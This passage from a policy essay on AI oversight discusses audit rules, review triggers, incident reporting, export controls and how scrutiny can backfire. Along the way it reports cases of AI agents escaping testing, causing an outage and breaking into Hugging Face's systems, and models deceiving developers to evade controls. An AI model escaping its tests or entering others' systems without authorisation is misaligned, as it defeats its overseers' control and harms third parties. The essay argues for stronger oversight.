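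It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such incidents. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. If the courts reject this reading, EU oversight would begin only when a company releases a model. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. New York's quarterly summaries are better in this respect because they cover the risks of using models internally.

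Congress has not passed a law of this kind. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new audit, incident reporting and risk disclosure requirements on developers. A new version, which one of the bill's sponsors outlined on 19 November, would leave stricter state laws in place (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). It would also require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the bill's chances, but President Trump could still veto it.

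The weakest point in the American rules is the choice of auditor. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the White House accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. In Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor. Desai asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who will audit the auditors, though she runs a company that sells such audits.

California's SB 813 lets recognised auditors accept payment from the company they assess, but forbids any payment that depends on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The rule is sensible but probably doesn't go far enough. New York's garages could not charge more for passing a car either, and competition for customers still made them lenient. A regulator could remove most of the temptation to be lenient by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee on the whole industry.

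### Events that should prompt a review

A trigger works best if the regulator publishes it in advance and applies it to everyone. The extra review can be short. For a developer, it might take a week and cover any tests the company has shortened since the last review, who can stop a release, and whether staff have warned of a problem that nobody has dealt with.

| Event | Reason to expect more risk | What to check | Main weakness |
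|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's release closes most of a leader's gap | In race models, a smaller lead allows less caution | Shortened tests and early releases | Releases are frequent |
| A developer runs short of money | Injuries rose at companies with more debt | Budgets for testing and security | Boeing and OpenAI had plenty of money |
| Several safety staff leave | The people who would notice a problem have gone | Unfinished warnings and vacant posts | People leave for many reasons |
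| An agency promises savings before a trial | Robodebt | The trial, the legal advice and the appeals process | Most savings plans do no such harm |
| Protests increase | Chinese police bought more AI in the next quarter | New purchases and new uses of old systems | Those in power may control the reviewer |
| War begins | Armies adopt systems faster and courts defer to them | Permissions and the ability to stop a system | Secrecy, and little evidence |

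Some of these events give useful warning. Robodebt's savings target appeared 19 months before newspapers reported incorrect debts. That was enough time to examine its pilot, in which most people had not responded. Police purchases in China rose in the quarter after unrest. If a legislature elsewhere expected the same pattern, it would have weeks or months to tighten data rules before new equipment arrived.

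Departures of safety staff are harder to interpret. In May 2024, the two leaders of an OpenAI team working on how to control very advanced AI left, and one of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had lost out to new products. A review then might have been worthwhile, but the Hugging Face break-in came 26 months later, so no one could have predicted its timing from the departures.

The most useful trigger for more scrutiny at OpenAI would have been the outage that its agents caused in early July. If OpenAI had needed a second opinion before restarting its tests, the reviewer would have had a specific reason to ask whether anyone had seen agents online before. Restarts after security incidents are also much rarer than rivals' releases, so this trigger would raise fewer false alarms.

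### Would better safeguards have changed known cases?

Outside evaluators who work inside a developer might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Before the break-in began, an evaluator with access to every team's records could have connected what one OpenAI team saw in May with the July outage.

Access alone would not be enough, since the FAA overruled its own inspectors on the 737 MAX. An embedded evaluator needs someone outside the developer to report to, and the power to delay a test while that person looks at the evidence. Evaluators can also grow too close to the people they work beside, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants permanently but limits how long each one may stay. OpenAI's four outside organisations will be less independent if the company can replace them whenever it likes.

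Whistleblower protection would probably have changed less at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that anyone hid the May warning or punished the people who raised it. The information just didn't get to where it was needed. Protection could help more with the longstanding security concerns that staff raised with executives and the board, and that anonymous sources later made public.

Several American laws now offer some protection. California's SB 53 covers people who disclose significant risks to health and safety (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Illinois bans contracts that stop certain employees from reporting violations and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

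Robodebt is a better case for such protection. If someone in the department had sent the Ombudsman the full legal advice in 2017, he could hardly have accepted that the scheme was lawful, and the government might have stopped it more than two years earlier. But Australia already had a law to protect public servants who disclosed wrongdoing, so legal protection alone was not enough. The American AI laws would not help such a person, because they apply to companies that train leading models, not to agencies that use simpler software.

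Incident reporting has a similar gap. New York requires developers to report incidents, but Trajectory Labs and Irregular, the contractors in the Gemini and Meta cases, do not appear to train leading models themselves. A developer's 72 hours to report begin only when it knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has happened, so a contractor's silence can delay the report indefinitely. Anyone may report a suspected incident to New York's new AI office, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), but nobody outside the developer has to. If contractors had the same duty, regulators could have learned of Meta's case within days.

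Extending the duty to contractors would achieve little if the incident were not reportable. California's SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers models that deceive their developer to escape the developer's controls, but only where this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody physically, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. A better definition would include any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems.

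Deadlines can also discourage a company from looking for incidents, because they start only once it has learned enough about one. OpenAI found some of its June incidents only because it searched its old data. Regulators could require developers to search their records regularly, and could also check some of those records themselves. New York's quarterly summaries would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack either. They are due 30 days after each quarter ends, so a summary covering the May warnings could have arrived as late as 30 July, more than two weeks after the break-in.

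One country's export controls on surveillance AI would have changed few of the known cases. In the trade data described earlier, the United States was the supplier in only about 9% of surveillance AI deals made by autocracies and weak democracies, so a ban agreed among many democracies could matter more than an American one. But a joint ban could not stop sales from China, and it would not have stopped Mali's phone surveillance system, because a consultant wrote that software with Claude's help and there was no finished product to stop at the border.

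Controls also depend on a government's willingness to obstruct its own exporters, as with the American rules on AI chips. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that officials at the US Commerce Department spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of smuggling restricted chips, until lawyers for the chipmaker Nvidia contacted them. The Justice Department then took over the case. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and it put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November 2026. Surveillance exporters are less important to the American economy than Nvidia, so they may find it harder to resist controls, but their products are much easier to copy.

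### Helping states that outsiders cannot inspect

None of these safeguards works in a country that refuses to admit inspectors and punishes whistleblowers. Rival governments usually respond with threats or sanctions. But both sides may want to prevent accidents and theft, in which case the rivals can offer help.

The best-known precedent is the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after the American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left thousands of nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, guarded by soldiers whose pay was losing its value. In December 1991, the United States approved up to $400 million from its defence budget to help secure and destroy them. The programme later paid for secure railway wagons and storage, cutting up missiles and bombers, and civilian research by scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills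 abroad.

The programme helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up all the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996, and it eventually helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. In 1994, American specialists also removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a poorly protected factory in Kazakhstan, with the Kazakh government's consent.

Help worked because the new governments needed money and did not want to lose the weapons, while the United States feared theft more than it feared helping a former enemy. American officials could also check that a missile had been destroyed. Cooperation stopped where the common interest ended. Russia never opened its military biological laboratories, and it ended most of the nuclear work in 2014, when relations with the United States broke down over Ukraine.

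A similar programme for AI could offer tools that protect model weights from theft, monitoring software that detects agents going beyond their instructions, and training for the staff who must stop them. A personalist regime might welcome this help, because its ruler has no reliable way of learning what his systems are doing. Foreign advisers could provide it without seeing the regime's most secret work.

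But unlike missiles, AI models can be copied, so a government could delete one in front of inspectors and keep a copy. The help would also be useful to a government that wanted to misuse its systems, since tools that make an agent obey its operators would make it obey a dictator too. The safest things to offer are therefore protection against theft and a reliable way to shut a system down. These could reduce loss of control and loss of custody, but would not prevent deliberate misuse.

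### When scrutiny makes matters worse

Scrutiny can encourage people to hide their failures. Suppose a company discovers an incident that nobody outside knows about. Reporting it would cost $10 million in fines and lost business. If the company hides it, there is a 5% chance that someone will expose it, at a cost of $100 million. Hiding it would therefore cost $5 million on average, so a company that cares only about money would keep quiet. If whistleblowers and outside evaluators raised the chance of exposure to 15%, hiding it would cost $15 million on average and the company would do better to report. A regulator could get the same result by cutting the cost of reporting to below $5 million.

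Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. An AI regulator could treat developers the same way, as long as it kept the full penalty for incidents they concealed.

Scrutiny may also add to the pressure that prompted it. If investors learned that a developer was under review because it was short of money, they might refuse to lend it more. American bank supervisors face the same problem and keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, partly because a bad rating could start a run. A review triggered by financial trouble should be private too, at least until it finds a serious fault. The drawback is that the public has to trust the regulator in the meantime, which is harder when the same officials also promote the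 industry.

Rivals can also exploit oversight. Anthropic benefits if governments act on its accusations against Chinese developers, and every other developer benefits if California's lawsuit slows OpenAI. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase tension over this. An accuser with a selfish motive can still be right, so a regulator should check such claims. A review is easier to defend if the regulator set the trigger before anyone knew which company would meet it first.

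Labelling a state as dangerous is riskier, because no regulator has authority over governments and the state may do more than sue. In January 2002, President George W. Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil", and a year later North Korea withdrew from the treaty that bans most countries from having nuclear weapons. The speech made it easier for North Korea's government to claim that it needed a deterrent. It did not create the nuclear programme, which was already about two decades old, and a separate dispute over uranium enrichment arose between the speech and the withdrawal.

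A public list of dangerous governments would also contain many mistakes, as the example of 160 countries showed. Insecure leaders tend to start fewer international crises than secure ones, so a government that labelled them threats would often antagonise leaders who were trying to avoid conflict. It could instead publish a list of the conduct that would lead it to restrict sales or warn its allies, such as surveillance of peaceful critics, and apply the same standard to its friends.
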